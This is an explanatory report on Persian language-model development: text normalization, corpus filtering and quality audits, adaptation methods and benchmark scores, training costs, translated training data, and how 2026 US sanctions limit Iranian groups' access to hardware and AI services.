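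Standard filters were deleting useful posts about programming and mathematics from Virgool, a blogging site, and penalizing pages on WikiShia for quoting the Quran and other Arabic sources. The rules were relaxed for these two sites, which had been inspected by hand. A general multilingual filter is likely to make both mistakes, because nobody is there to notice, for example, that Arabic quotations are normal in Persian religious writing.

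### One line of Persian under naab's rules

Another problem is that people type the formal sentence about Ali's books in several ways. Unicode, the standard list of characters, has separate Persian and Arabic characters for *kaf* (k) and *yeh* (y or i). The Persian kaf is number 1705 and the Arabic one is 1603. The Persian yeh is 1740 and the Arabic one is 1610. Someone with an Arabic keyboard layout will type كتاب‌هاي علي instead of کتاب‌های علی. At the start of a word, the two kafs look almost the same.

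The suffix in *ketābhāye* may also follow a half-space (the zero-width non-joiner), a full space or no space at all. The script that Sabouri and colleagues wrote for naab treats four of the possible spellings like this:

| Spelling | How it differs | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| کتاب‌های | Persian letters, half-space | Unchanged |
| كتاب‌هاي | Arabic kaf and yeh | کتاب‌های |
| کتابهای | No space before the suffix | Unchanged |
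| کتاب های | Full space before the suffix | Unchanged |

A Farsi word with a kaf, a yeh and a suffix can be spelled 12 ways, because each letter has an Arabic and a Persian form and the suffix can be attached in three ways. The cleaning script replaces the Arabic letters with Persian ones, leaving three spellings. It keeps the half-spaces that writers typed but does not insert missing ones.

Without this step, a model receives 12 different strings for one word. A tokenizer trained on clean text may have کتاب ("book") as a single piece, which won't match كتاب, the same word typed with an Arabic ك. The tokenizer would have to cut the second spelling into smaller pieces, perhaps ك and تاب, the Persian word for a swing. A large model can learn from context that the two spellings mean the same thing, but this takes training text, which is scarce in a lower-resource language. Sabouri and colleagues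 did not measure how much their substitutions help. A developer who standardizes the training text should do the same to users' questions, or people with Arabic keyboards will be typing words the model has rarely seen.

A filter that deleted the Arabic letters would be worse than no cleaning. It would turn كتاب‌هاي ("books of") into تاب‌ها ("swings"). naab's script avoids this by letting common Arabic characters through the filter and then replacing them.

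Standardizing spelling also helps remove duplicates. Two of the five words in the sentence contain a kaf or a yeh. If that is typical, only about 8 percent of five-word sequences contain neither letter, so two copies of an article, one typed with Persian letters and the other with Arabic ones, would share very few sequences. MinHash would keep both copies unless the program standardized the letters first, as Matina's does.

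Cleaning can remove meaning too. Sabouri and colleagues' list of permitted characters omits digits and Latin letters, so applying it strictly would delete the year from a sentence about the 1979 revolution and any company name written in English. They also replace ۆ, a letter of Sorani Kurdish, with the Persian و, which would make any Kurdish sentence that got into the corpus look more like Persian. Matina's rules remove vowel marks from web pages. Few writers use these marks, but those who do may be showing which of several words with the same spelling, such as گرد, they mean.

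naab's last rule deletes lines with fewer than a set number of words, counted by spaces. Sabouri and colleagues left the number as a setting. If it were five, the formal sentence about Ali's books would just survive, and the informal one, which has four words, would not. If it were six, the rule would delete the carefully spelled sentence but keep the one with a full space inside *ketābhāye*, because the extra space makes it six words long.

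Many people type Persian messages in Latin letters, such as *ketabaye ali tu madresas* ("Ali's books are at school"). This text is very unlikely to survive filtering. naab's filter would delete every letter and then remove the empty line. Matina discards web documents in which more than half the characters are not Persian.

The large multilingual collections would probably lose a Persian message in Latin letters earlier, at language identification. OpenLID's Persian labels cover only the Arabic script, and a fastText classifier has to choose from the labels it has, so the message would end up under another language or fall below the cut-off. OpenLID-v2 made a similar error with Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. It had a label only for the Cyrillic form, so it classed most Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian and some as Croatian.

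### What readers found in HPLT 3.0

Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read random samples of HPLT 3.0, averaging 348 documents per language. The readers marked four faults: pornography, which was rare in nearly every language; extraction artefacts, such as stray menus, run-together headings and cut-off text; unnatural text, such as keyword lists and obvious machine translation; and text in the wrong language. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals.

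| Language | Extraction artefacts | Unnatural text | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian Persian | 35–45% | 8–15% | 1–4% |
| Finnish | 15–20% | 7–11% | 0% |
| Bosnian | 52–62% | 3–8% | 66–75% |

Artefacts are the most common fault in the Persian sample, about twice as common as in the Finnish one. They are also common in English, where the range is 29 to 43 percent. A document with an artefact can still be useful. For example, if the menu were left at the top of Ali's story, the reader would mark the page as having an artefact, but the story would still be there.

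Little of the Persian sample was in the wrong language, while most of the Bosnian sample was misplaced Serbian. In the sample of Asturian, a language of northern Spain, 19 to 31 percent was in the wrong language, often Spanish. Persian does well partly because Dari, its nearest relative in the same script, has much less text online. The inspection covered only pages that reached the Persian collection, so it doesn't measure how many Persian pages the corpus lost because the classifier rejected them or put them elsewhere.

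Oepen and colleagues warn that the guidelines for artefacts and unnatural text were fuzzy and that the readers' judgements were subjective. Of two people who read Czech samples, one marked 34 percent of the texts as unnatural and the other 1 percent. The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for how strict each reader was, so the uncertainty about the Persian estimate of 8 to 15 percent is much wider than that range. The Persian reader of HPLT v2 found a quarter of the documents unnatural, and the lower figure for version 3.0 could reflect better filtering or a more tolerant reader.

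### Which losses can be repaired

Letter forms are the easiest to fix, since replacing the Arabic kaf and yeh takes a few lines of code. Restoring missing half-spaces is harder but still routine, and needs a program that recognizes Persian suffixes. Extraction artefacts can be repaired if the original pages survive in web archives, because anyone can run a better extraction program on them. Text from poor scans can be improved in the same way if someone has kept the images.

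Language identification is harder to repair. Fedorova and colleagues added a label for Serbian in Latin letters to OpenLID-v3 and tested it on 110 Serbian documents that the old version had classed as Bosnian or Croatian. The new version recognized half of them and labeled no other documents as Serbian. When they accepted a label only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed, they identified under 4 percent of the Serbian documents. Across languages, requiring agreement gives the cleanest collections, and the HPLT team used it for the next release, HPLT 4.0. But it also discards a lot of genuine text in languages that are hard to classify.

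For Persian, this suggests training one classifier on examples in Latin letters and another only to tell Iranian Persian from Dari. Fedorova and colleagues recommend a specialized classifier like the second for the two written forms of Norwegian. Somebody would first have to collect and label the examples, because Persian lacks such labelled data.

Filtering can be reversed if the builders keep the text they removed. The FineWeb2 team released a version of its collection from before the quality filters, and Sabouri and colleagues released naab's raw text. The HPLT team planned to include in version 4.0 all its documents from before deduplication and filtering, nearly 500 terabytes compressed. A Persian group could take the Persian part of such a release and apply its own rules, as Hosseinbeigi and colleagues did with CulturaX and MADLAD-400.

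Better software won't settle what those rules should be, though. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues removed short social media replies because most had little content or were abusive. A group that wants a model to understand how people type to their friends might want to keep the harmless ones, but would have to accept more noise.

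## How much text it takes to adapt a model to Persian

Step 3 of the naab argument is that first adapting a pre-trained model to a language takes a huge corpus. Iranian researchers have since adapted several models to Persian, mostly with 2 to 5 billion tokens of raw text, or roughly one or two billion words, compared with 15 billion words in naab. Their models learned Persian, but models that Google and Meta had trained on many languages from the start often did better.

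### What adaptation changes in a model

A language model stores two lists of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, one for reading the token and one for predicting it, so adding Persian tokens means adding more lists. In *Extending LLMs to New Languages*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Sadeghi and colleagues (2024) added Persian tokens to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, in which each list has 4,096 numbers. They chose 20,000 Persian tokens from 4 GB of text. Llama 2 already had about a tenth of these, so its vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 49,816 tokens. The lists for all 49,816 contain 408 million numbers, or 6 percent of the model.

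Training only the lists takes little compute, but it doesn't teach a model to write Persian. After this stage, the team asked the model to continue a sentence saying that Iran is a country in the Middle East, and it just repeated the statement in a different order. After they trained more of the model, it continued with Iran's area and population in fluent sentences.

Most of the other parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full continued pre-training can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each matrix *W* as it was and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. The model then uses

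*W*′ = *W* + (α / *r*) · *B* · *A*

Here *r* is the rank, the number of rows in *A* and columns in *B*, and α is a fixed number that scales the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *A* and *B* together have 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Using rank 8 throughout Llama 2, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues added about 20 million trainable numbers to the model's 6.9 billion.

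A low rank saves a lot of memory because it leaves fewer numbers to adjust, and training software stores several extra values for each one. It also limits how much the model can change. The team chose rank 8 because their eight GPUs, the processors used for training, had limited memory. They think a higher rank would have improved the model's Persian.

Akhlaghi and colleagues made Persian-Phi in stages that each needed different data. They used a rank-4 adapter while introducing the new tokens and a rank-64 adapter, with about 200 million parameters, in the main phase.

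| Stage | What the training changed | Data |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens | Lists for the new tokens, small LoRA add-on | 500 million tokens of translated children's stories |
| Continued pre-training | All token lists, larger LoRA add-on | 4.74 billion tokens, mostly Persian web text |
| Instruction tuning | Lists for the new tokens, medium LoRA add-on | 63,000 Persian and 50,000 English requests with answers, 30,000 translated sentence pairs |

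Adding tokens for a new language does not always help. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes an adaptation of Google's Gemma 4 to Armenian, in which the team first tried adding Armenian tokens to a small version of the model. After 2 billion tokens of training, the extended model's error in predicting Armenian text was 40 to 45 percent higher than that of the original model with no Armenian training. The error was measured per byte of text, so it didn't depend on the tokenizer. The team therefore kept Google's tokenizer, which splits an Armenian word into 4.15 tokens on average, compared with 5.31 for Qwen3.5 and 12.2 for Llama 3.1. More text or better starting values for the new tokens might have changed the result.

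Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, found a less disruptive way to add tokens to a model made by their company, Liquid AI. They resumed the merging process that built the original vocabulary, using text in many languages, so every new token corresponds exactly to a sequence of old ones. For example, a new token for *raft* (went) might stand for the old tokens for its three Persian letters. The new tokenizer needs 2.4 times fewer tokens for Hindi and 2.6 times fewer for Vietnamese. But the method is meant for companies that designed the original tokenizer, and most groups adapting a model to Persian start from somebody else's.

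PersianMind and Persian-Phi were given added Persian tokens and trained on 2 and 4.7 billion tokens, not far above the amount at which the Armenian experiment failed. They had more to gain, because the Llama 2 tokenizer cuts Persian into single letters. Akhlaghi and colleagues warmed up Persian-Phi on translated stories, but they had too little GPU time to train a second model without this step, so they could not measure how much it helped. In early trials without it, training was slower and unstable.

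### How the adapted Persian models score

PersianMind, the University of Tehran's Llama 2 adaptation and Persian-Phi all start from models released in 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but they are still useful for comparing methods. Akhlaghi and colleagues report results from the Open Persian LLM Leaderboard, which consists of five multiple-choice tests. The Iranian company PartAI ran the tests, made one of the models, Dorna2, and provided the GPUs for Persian-Phi. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests: school science questions (ARC Easy), Persian exam questions (AUT) and harder academic questions (MMLU Pro).

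| Model | Parameters | Added Persian training | ARC Easy | AUT | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | None | 36.8 | 35.1 | 17.9 |
| Persian-Phi | 3.9 billion | 4.7 billion tokens, then instructions | 64.7 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Maral | 7.2 billion | Translated instructions only | 44.5 | 36.1 | 16.0 |
| PersianMind | 6.8 billion | 2 billion tokens | 58.9 | 45.4 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.6 billion | None | 71.3 | 49.9 | 16.2 |
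| Llama 3.1 | 8.0 billion | None | 78.4 | 54.2 | 21.0 |
| Dorna2 | 8.0 billion | Unpublished data | 75.3 | 53.5 | 24.1 |

Persian-Phi is the clearest case for adaptation. It scored 64.7 percent on the science questions, up from 36.8 percent for Phi-3 Mini, the English model it was adapted from. Its score on the harder academic questions did not improve. Akhlaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, which they consider too short for questions that need longer chains of reasoning.

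Comparing Maral with PersianMind suggests that a model starting with little Persian needs raw text as well as instructions. Maral, which was trained only on translated instructions, scored 14 points lower than PersianMind on the science questions and 9 points lower on the Persian exam. Some of the gap could come from their different starting models, Mistral for Maral and Llama 2 for PersianMind.

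Gemma 2 did better than Persian-Phi on four of the five tests, with two thirds as many parameters and no added Persian training, which weakens the case for adaptation. Llama 3.1 also beat Dorna2, its Persian adaptation, on four of the five. A company that includes some Persian among trillions of training tokens may therefore give a model better Persian than a small group can add later. Model size probably matters too. *MELAC* (2025), a set of Persian tests with a focus on Iranian culture, reports that larger models in a family tend to do better than smaller ones.

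Developers in 2026 have taken this into account when choosing their starting models. *Soro* (2026), which describes a Tajik chatbot, first compared several open models on Tajik tests. Google's Gemma 3 did best overall, and its tokenizer split Tajik into the fewest pieces. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was only about 55 percent as accurate as the larger Gemma 3 model. The team then continued pre-training the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes Hebrew models, also checked how compactly each candidate's tokenizer encoded Hebrew. Such teams start from models that already have some ability in the language, so step 3 applies to fewer projects than it did in 2022.

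### More text or better text

The Persian-Phi team trained on only about a tenth of Targoman, a corpus of 41 billion tokens and more than 75 million documents. Their first filters cut it to 12.4 million documents, partly by keeping news from only one agency, YJC, to avoid near-identical reports. Quality rules removed another 3.5 million documents and deduplication removed 2.8 million, which left 6.1 million documents containing 4.3 billion tokens. The team also used the Persian Wikipedia twice to give it more weight.

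A developer who wants 4 billion clean tokens may therefore need to start with a much larger corpus, which supports the naab paper's argument. But the biggest cut was partly a choice about news, and the 2020 Persian NLP collection would probably have been enough for a project of this size, depending on how much of it passed the filters.

The best Persian test of quality against quantity comes from *Hakim* (Sarmadi, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025), a project to build Persian text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a program search for texts by meaning. The team collected 11.2 billion tokens from 46 Iranian websites and cleaned each site separately, removing advertisements and repeated phrases that general filters would miss. About 43 percent of this collection, called Corpesia, is news and 19 percent is the Persian Wikipedia. The team also had 6.8 billion tokens of blog posts from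 hmBlogs and 8.5 million search queries.

They then trained two small BERT-family models with the same tokenizer and settings, one on their own data and one on Targoman. The model trained on less text did better on six of eight tests.

| Test | Hakim team's data | Targoman |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (DeepSentiPers) | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| Sentiment (MirasOpinion) | 84.2 | 85.1 |
| Question answering (PQuAD) | 88.5 | 87.9 |
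| Conversational questions (PCoQA) | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Names in tweets (ParsTwiner) | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| Names (MultiCoNER) | 60.7 | 59.6 |
| Inference (FarsTail) | 85.4 | 81.1 |
| Paraphrased questions (ParsiNLU) | 80.4 | 80.3 |

The average lead is less than one point, and most of it comes from the inference test. Differences of a few tenths could easily reverse if the team trained the models again. Still, at least 23 billion extra tokens of Persian gave a model of this kind no overall advantage. When the team kept the data fixed but swapped in another Persian model's tokenizer, the average score fell by 0.9 points, which is about the size of the lead.

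A small BERT model can make use of only a limited amount of text, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models with billions of parameters. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues came closer to testing adaptation when they trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model of the same general type, on 54.7 billion tokens of their Matina corpus. That is several times as many tokens as naab has words. The model's score for recognizing emotions rose from 32.5 to 56.5, but its score for sentiment about particular product features rose by less than a point, and its scores for answering questions and finding names fell slightly.

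Research on other languages supports this. When Oepen and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens from different collections, the models trained on MADLAD-400, an older and smaller collection than their own HPLT 3.0, had the best average score across seven languages. In a separate Spanish test, removing bad text helped more than being very selective about good text. A model trained on the lowest-rated pages did clearly worse than one trained on a random sample, while one trained on only the highest-rated pages did no better than the random sample. Oepen and colleagues suggest that the best pages may be too similar to one another.

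*Fanar 2.0* (2026), a paper on a group of Arabic models, concludes from the team's earlier work that quality matters much more than quantity in continued pre-training. The team reasons that the starting model has already seen trillions of tokens, so another few billion ordinary ones add little.

### What the training costs

During training, a model makes a prediction and then works backwards to adjust its parameters. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations on the way forward and four on the way back. The total is therefore about

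operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Adapting an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, roughly one pass through naab, takes 6 × 8 billion × 40 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations.

Two finished projects give an idea of how long that takes. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), a study of how different kinds of web text affect a model, training a model with 1.82 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens took 84 hours on 64 GPUs, or 5,376 GPU-hours. That is about 2.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour. (The paper gives 10,752 hours because each GPU contains two chips, counted separately.) Training Persian-Phi took about 12 days on two RTX 3090 gaming cards, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour by the same formula. This is a slight overestimate, because LoRA skips some of the backward computation.

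| Project | Operations | GPU-hours at 2.0 × 10¹⁷ an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Persian-Phi: 3.85 billion parameters, 4.7 billion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | about 540 (actual: 576) |
| 8 billion parameters, 4.7 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | about 1,100 |
| 8 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ | about 9,500 |
| 27 billion parameters, from random parameters | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 0.5 to 5 million |

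The range in the last row is the Fanar team's estimate of what a competitive model would need, and it is why they adapted Gemma 3 instead.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on all of naab would cost about $9,500 for each dollar of hourly GPU rent, or about $19,000 at $2 an hour. GPUs that worked twice as fast would cut the time to about 4,700 hours. Training on as much text as Persian-Phi used would cost about an eighth as much, or $2,300 at $2 an hour. These figures cover one successful run, and most projects also need trial runs.

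A small corpus limits what a model can learn, but a small group may not be able to afford training on a large one. Both Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues and the Persian-Phi team say that hardware restricted what they could do, and neither team used all the available Persian text.

### Machine-translated text

A group with too little text in its own language can translate some from English. The largest experiment of this kind covers 36 mostly European languages, but not Persian. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) used several translation programs to turn about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 4.8 trillion tokens in those languages. This produced 182 times as much Maltese text as HPLT 3.0 has, and 153 times as much Irish text.

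To test whether translated text is useful for training, researchers trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, some on translations and others on text from HPLT v2 that people had written in the language. In Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations matched the final average score of the others after only 28 billion tokens. After 100 billion, they scored about 15 percent higher.

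That is a large gain, but it may not come from translation itself. Idahl and colleagues picked the English pages with a stricter quality filter than the native text had been through, so the better source pages could have helped in spite of the translation. For a smaller language the distinction might not matter much in practice, because a filter as strict as the English one would leave very little native text.

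The tests may also favour translations, because many standard tests are translated from English. For Norwegian, Idahl and colleagues used tests written by Norwegians. Models trained on native text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and they stayed ahead throughout training. A language model acting as judge rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on native text. Human readers judging fluency more often preferred the models trained on native text in five of six languages, though half of the 482 human judgements were for Swedish.

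Persian would probably lose more than Norwegian, because Iranian customs are further from what English web pages describe. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) includes 315 questions about such customs. In one, a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon, because Persian tradition divides foods into "hot" and "cold" and considers melon a cold food, bad for a sore throat. Even a good machine translation of an English page on treating a fever is unlikely to mention this.

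A combination may work best. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained small models on text translated into Indonesian and Tamil and then continued with native text. Their best-known comparison, between models of 774 million parameters, gave these results:

| Test | Native text only | Translated text, then native |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2 | 92.1 |
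| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Indonesian inference | 56.6 | 61.4 |
| Indonesian toxicity detection | 54.7 | 48.3 |

The models in the second column had seen much less native text, 1 billion tokens instead of 4.3 billion in Indonesian and 2.5 billion instead of 5 billion in Tamil. The Tamil result is surprising because the translation program was very poor, scoring 4.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. But the translations did not help models recognize abusive Indonesian, probably because what counts as an insult depends on the culture. These models are small, and the translations might be less useful when adapting a good multilingual model.

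Translation also takes computing time. One program Idahl and colleagues used, a 9-billion-parameter language model, produced about 1,000 tokens a second on each GPU. At that speed, producing 40 billion tokens of Persian would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than training the 8-billion-parameter model on them. Their much smaller translation programs handled 700 million words in 23 hours on two GPUs, so a corpus with as many words as naab would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. These smaller programs translate less fluently, and Idahl and colleagues found that models trained on their output were less fluent too.

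### When raw text is the limit and when instructions are

Naab and its successors don't contain enough text to train a large Persian model from random parameters. The Fanar team's estimate works out to between 0.6 and 6 trillion tokens for a 27-billion-parameter model. HPLT v2 has 88.6 billion Persian words, probably 180 to 270 billion tokens, which is less than half of the lower figure even before deduplication.

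Much less text is enough to teach a small model grammar. Oepen and colleagues trained a model with about 275 million parameters for each of 57 languages and tested whether each model could tell a correct sentence from one with a grammatical error. The models averaged 93.5 percent, slightly more than a much larger multilingual model from Google. The Basque model scored 97.4 percent, though HPLT 3.0 has only 3.2 billion tokens of Basque.

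Goldfish, a 2024 family of small models, used even less text, at most 1 GB per language, which would be about 116 million words in Persian. When it came out, it was the best system for many languages on the same kind of grammar test, though Oepen and colleagues' models have since overtaken it. Goldfish models did much worse than large multilingual ones at reasoning, which requires knowledge that a gigabyte of text in one language doesn't supply.

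A few billion tokens seem to be enough to adapt a model into a usable one, and developers with less text can repeat it. The Armenian team used its web text, about 3.3 billion tokens, roughly twice. They repeated a smaller collection of scientific and technical text seven to nine times and found that this still helped. Amharic has only 196 million words in HPLT v2. Even at three tokens a word, a developer would have to repeat all of it more than three times to match the training of PersianMind and eight times to match Persian-Phi, so Step 3 is a real obstacle for languages like Amharic.

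In Persian, instructions are often scarcer than raw text. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues compared the two by leaving each out in turn. The table shows average scores on Persian tasks. In classification tasks, the model chooses an answer. In generation tasks, it writes a summary or translation, which is scored by its overlap with a human one.

| Training of Llama 2 | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
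| Instructions in both languages, no raw Persian text | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 13 GB of raw Persian text, instructions in both languages | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 13 GB of raw Persian text, English and translation instructions only | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Adding the raw text, about 1.5 billion words, improved the model's writing but not its ability to choose the right answer. Removing the Persian instructions hurt both. The model's score for deciding whether one sentence follows from another fell from 0.72 to 0.32, no better than guessing. Some of this drop may be because the instructions included tasks very similar to the tests. Raw text also made later instruction more effective. After each model learned from only 100 Persian multiple-choice questions, the one with the most Persian training went from the worst of the three to the best, by a small margin.

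Few of these instructions came from Persian speakers. Of the 197,970 Persian examples Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues used, 5,198 were news summaries from a Persian dataset, and nearly all the rest were translated from English. The 63,000 Persian examples in Persian-Phi were also translations, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Translation works well enough for general requests, such as asking for a recipe, but a translated dataset won't include questions about Persian customs, such as how to politely refuse a host's first two offers.

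The wrong training can also make a model worse at such things. In Sakhaeirad and colleagues' test, a model had to accept descriptions of people who follow Iranian customs and reject descriptions of people who break them. Llama 3.1 accepted 63 percent of the first kind and rejected 73 percent of the second. Dorna2, its Persian adaptation, accepted many more descriptions of both kinds. It accepted 91 percent of the first kind but rejected only 30 percent of the second, so average accuracy fell from 68 to about 61 percent. Sakhaeirad and colleagues blame continued pre-training on Persian text, but Dorna2's training data are unpublished. According to *TARAZ*, an earlier Dorna model had been trained only on Persian instructions. Instructions with few examples of disagreement could also make a model accept too many descriptions.

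A Persian group starting from a recent multilingual model would probably gain more from several thousand varied requests and answers written by Persian speakers, including some where the right answer is no, than from another 10 billion words of web text. Even before the naab corpus was released, a group starting from a model with almost no Persian could get the few billion tokens it needed.

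## Who is able to adapt large models

In the naab paper, Sabouri and colleagues argue that a shortage of text leaves adaptation to a few companies or countries. A few organisations do control much of what the work requires, but for Persian, text is one of the things they control least. Computing power is far more concentrated, and American sanctions make it even harder for Iranian groups to get.

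### What a group needs and who has it

The table takes a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters as its example and lists what a group needs to adapt it to Persian.

| Input | Rough amount | Who holds it | Position of an Iranian university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | A few billion tokens | Hugging Face, Google, the HPLT consortium, Iranian teams | Can download it |
| Base model | One model with published weights | Mostly Chinese and American companies | Can download it |
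| Computing power | About 1,100 GPU-hours for one run | Cloud providers, large AI companies, some Iranian firms | Has a little |
| Instruction data | Thousands of requests with good answers | Chatbot operators, some Iranian firms | Has mostly translations |
| Skilled people | A small team | Universities in many countries | Has them |
| Outside services | Chatbots, translation, rented GPUs | Mostly American companies | Has little legal access |

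Raw text now takes longer to download than to clean. The naab team's script processed about 1 GB a minute on one server, so it would clean all 129 GB in a little over two hours. Payande cites a measurement by the internet company Cloudflare that put Iranian bandwidth at 4.8 megabits a second in November 2023. At that speed, downloading the 305 GB of Persian in FineWeb2 would take almost six days. Universities usually have faster connections, and Sabouri and colleagues thank Sharif University for the connection that let them upload naab.

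Instruction data is concentrated in fewer organizations than raw text because the best of it comes from real users' requests, which the operators of popular chatbots collect. OpenAI presumably has a great many conversations in Persian that web crawlers can't reach. There are good privacy reasons not to publish them, but without them, open projects must rely on translated requests or pay people to write new ones.

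Iran has plenty of people who can adapt large models. University groups in Tehran wrote many of the papers on Persian models and corpora. Iranian school students won one gold, two silver and one bronze medal at the 2026 international AI Olympiad in Kazakhstan, according to *Pezeshkian congratulates Iran’s AI Olympiad team on four-medal haul at IOAI 2026* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state's English-language news channel. In Press TV's *Iran ranks among world’s top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026), the vice president for science puts the country between 12th and 14th in the world. The medals are better evidence, because such rankings depend on what is counted and he was describing his own field.

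### Text without hardware, or hardware without text

Even if Iranian universities had the whole open Persian corpus, they would still need enough hardware to train on it. HPLT v2 alone holds perhaps 180 to 270 billion tokens of Persian. On the two gaming graphics cards that Akhlaghi and colleagues used to train Persian-Phi, one pass through that much text with an 8-billion-parameter model would take between two and a half and almost four years.

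The universities would therefore use a small part of the disk, as they do now. They could build better filters, a classifier that separates Iranian Persian from Dari, small models for searching text or recognizing names, and adapted models trained on a few billion tokens, but they can already do all of this because they can download the text. The disk would be most useful during a shutdown like those of 2026, when a group that had not downloaded a corpus would have struggled to get one.

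If the universities shared 1,000 modern GPUs but had no open Persian corpora, they could start by translating English text. At the speed of the 9-billion-parameter translation model that Idahl and colleagues used, producing as much text as Persian-Phi used would take 1,300 GPU-hours, or a little over an hour on all 1,000 GPUs. A model trained on these translations would probably write passable Persian but know little about Iranian life.

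They could also collect Persian text again. A crawler inside Iran could reach the roughly 600 sites that block foreign visitors, which Common Crawl can't. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues crawled 14.8 billion tokens for Matina, about three times what Persian-Phi needed. Universities could also scan their libraries. Within months the group would probably have enough text for adaptation, including some that no foreign corpus contains.

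With that much hardware, they could even train a 27-billion-parameter model from random parameters, which would take between three weeks and seven months if the Fanar team's estimate is right. They would have to train it mostly on English, because there isn't enough Persian text.

Giving Iranian researchers hardware would clearly help them more than giving them text, because they know how to make up for missing text but can't make GPUs.

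### American rules on hardware

The United States forbids most exports of goods and services to Iran unless the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office, allows them. OFAC can do this through a general licence, which is a standing permission for a whole category of transactions, or a specific licence, which covers one applicant.

The most relevant general licence is in OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024). It lets Americans supply Iranians with software, services and some devices for communicating over the internet. When OFAC adopted the rule, it also announced a limit on the computing power of the laptops, tablets and personal computers that Americans could send, out of concern that buyers could link many of them into one powerful computer. The US government is therefore unlikely to license a shipment of data-centre GPUs, and it also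 has separate export controls on advanced AI chips.

These rules haven't kept all useful hardware out of Iran. Persian-Phi, for example, used two gaming cards. The rules probably matter most for large clusters. A laboratory might find two or eight cards through resellers, but thousands of matching GPUs with fast connections between them are much harder to buy quietly.

The 2024 licence covers some services that help with adaptation, including automated translation, e-learning platforms and the cloud services that support them. It does not name language models, and renting GPUs to train one would probably fall outside it unless the model served one of the listed purposes. The Iranian government may receive only free, publicly available services. That limit could also apply to state universities, depending on whether OFAC counts them as part of the government. The licence also excludes web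 hosting for companies in Iran.

### The sanctions of August and September 2026

The communications licence remained in place through at least early September 2026, after the Treasury began a new sanctions campaign called Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026), updated on 8 September, lists nine suspended permissions, including three that concern education and conferences, but not the communications licence.

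According to *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026), a note by the American law firm Davis Polk, the suspended licences had allowed American universities to sign student exchange agreements with Iranian ones, recruit Iranian professors and run entrance examinations for Iranian applicants. They had also allowed Iranian residents to take part in many public conferences in the United States and other countries. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, expects the suspension to affect conference organisers and universities with Iranian exchanges.

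Some publishing activity is still permitted, according to Davis Polk. An Iranian team could therefore probably still publish a paper on a Persian model with an American publisher, but might need a specific licence to present it at a conference with American organisers. Such licences have become very hard to get. OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) announced on 10 September that officials would deny applications by default, with narrow exceptions such as a risk to life. It also reported that an individual had agreed to pay $1,427,230 to settle a case over advising a leading Iranian software company.

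Companies outside the United States also face more risk. In its determination of 24 August, OFAC (2026) added technology to the sectors of Iran's economy that can lead to secondary sanctions, which apply to foreigners who deal with Iran. International Trade Insights (2026) notes that OFAC did not define the sector. A cloud company in Dubai considering renting GPUs to a start-up in Tehran would have to guess whether the deal could cut it off from American banks. Davis Polk, however, argues that the change adds little to the Treasury's existing powers and mainly signals its priorities.

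### Chatbots and programming interfaces

Adaptation projects often rely on commercial models. Persian-Phi, for example, used GPT-3.5 and Google Translate. Developers usually access such models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* did not include Iran, and OpenAI says on a help page that it does not support its API in unlisted places. In June 2026, Google did not list Iran or Afghanistan.

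| Country | OpenAI's API | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Not listed | Not listed |
| Afghanistan | Listed | Not listed |
| Tajikistan | Listed | Listed |

Among the three countries, those with more open text in their variety of Persian have less access to these services. Tajikistan has the least text and the fullest access, while Iran has the most text and no listed access. A shortage of text can't explain this pattern.

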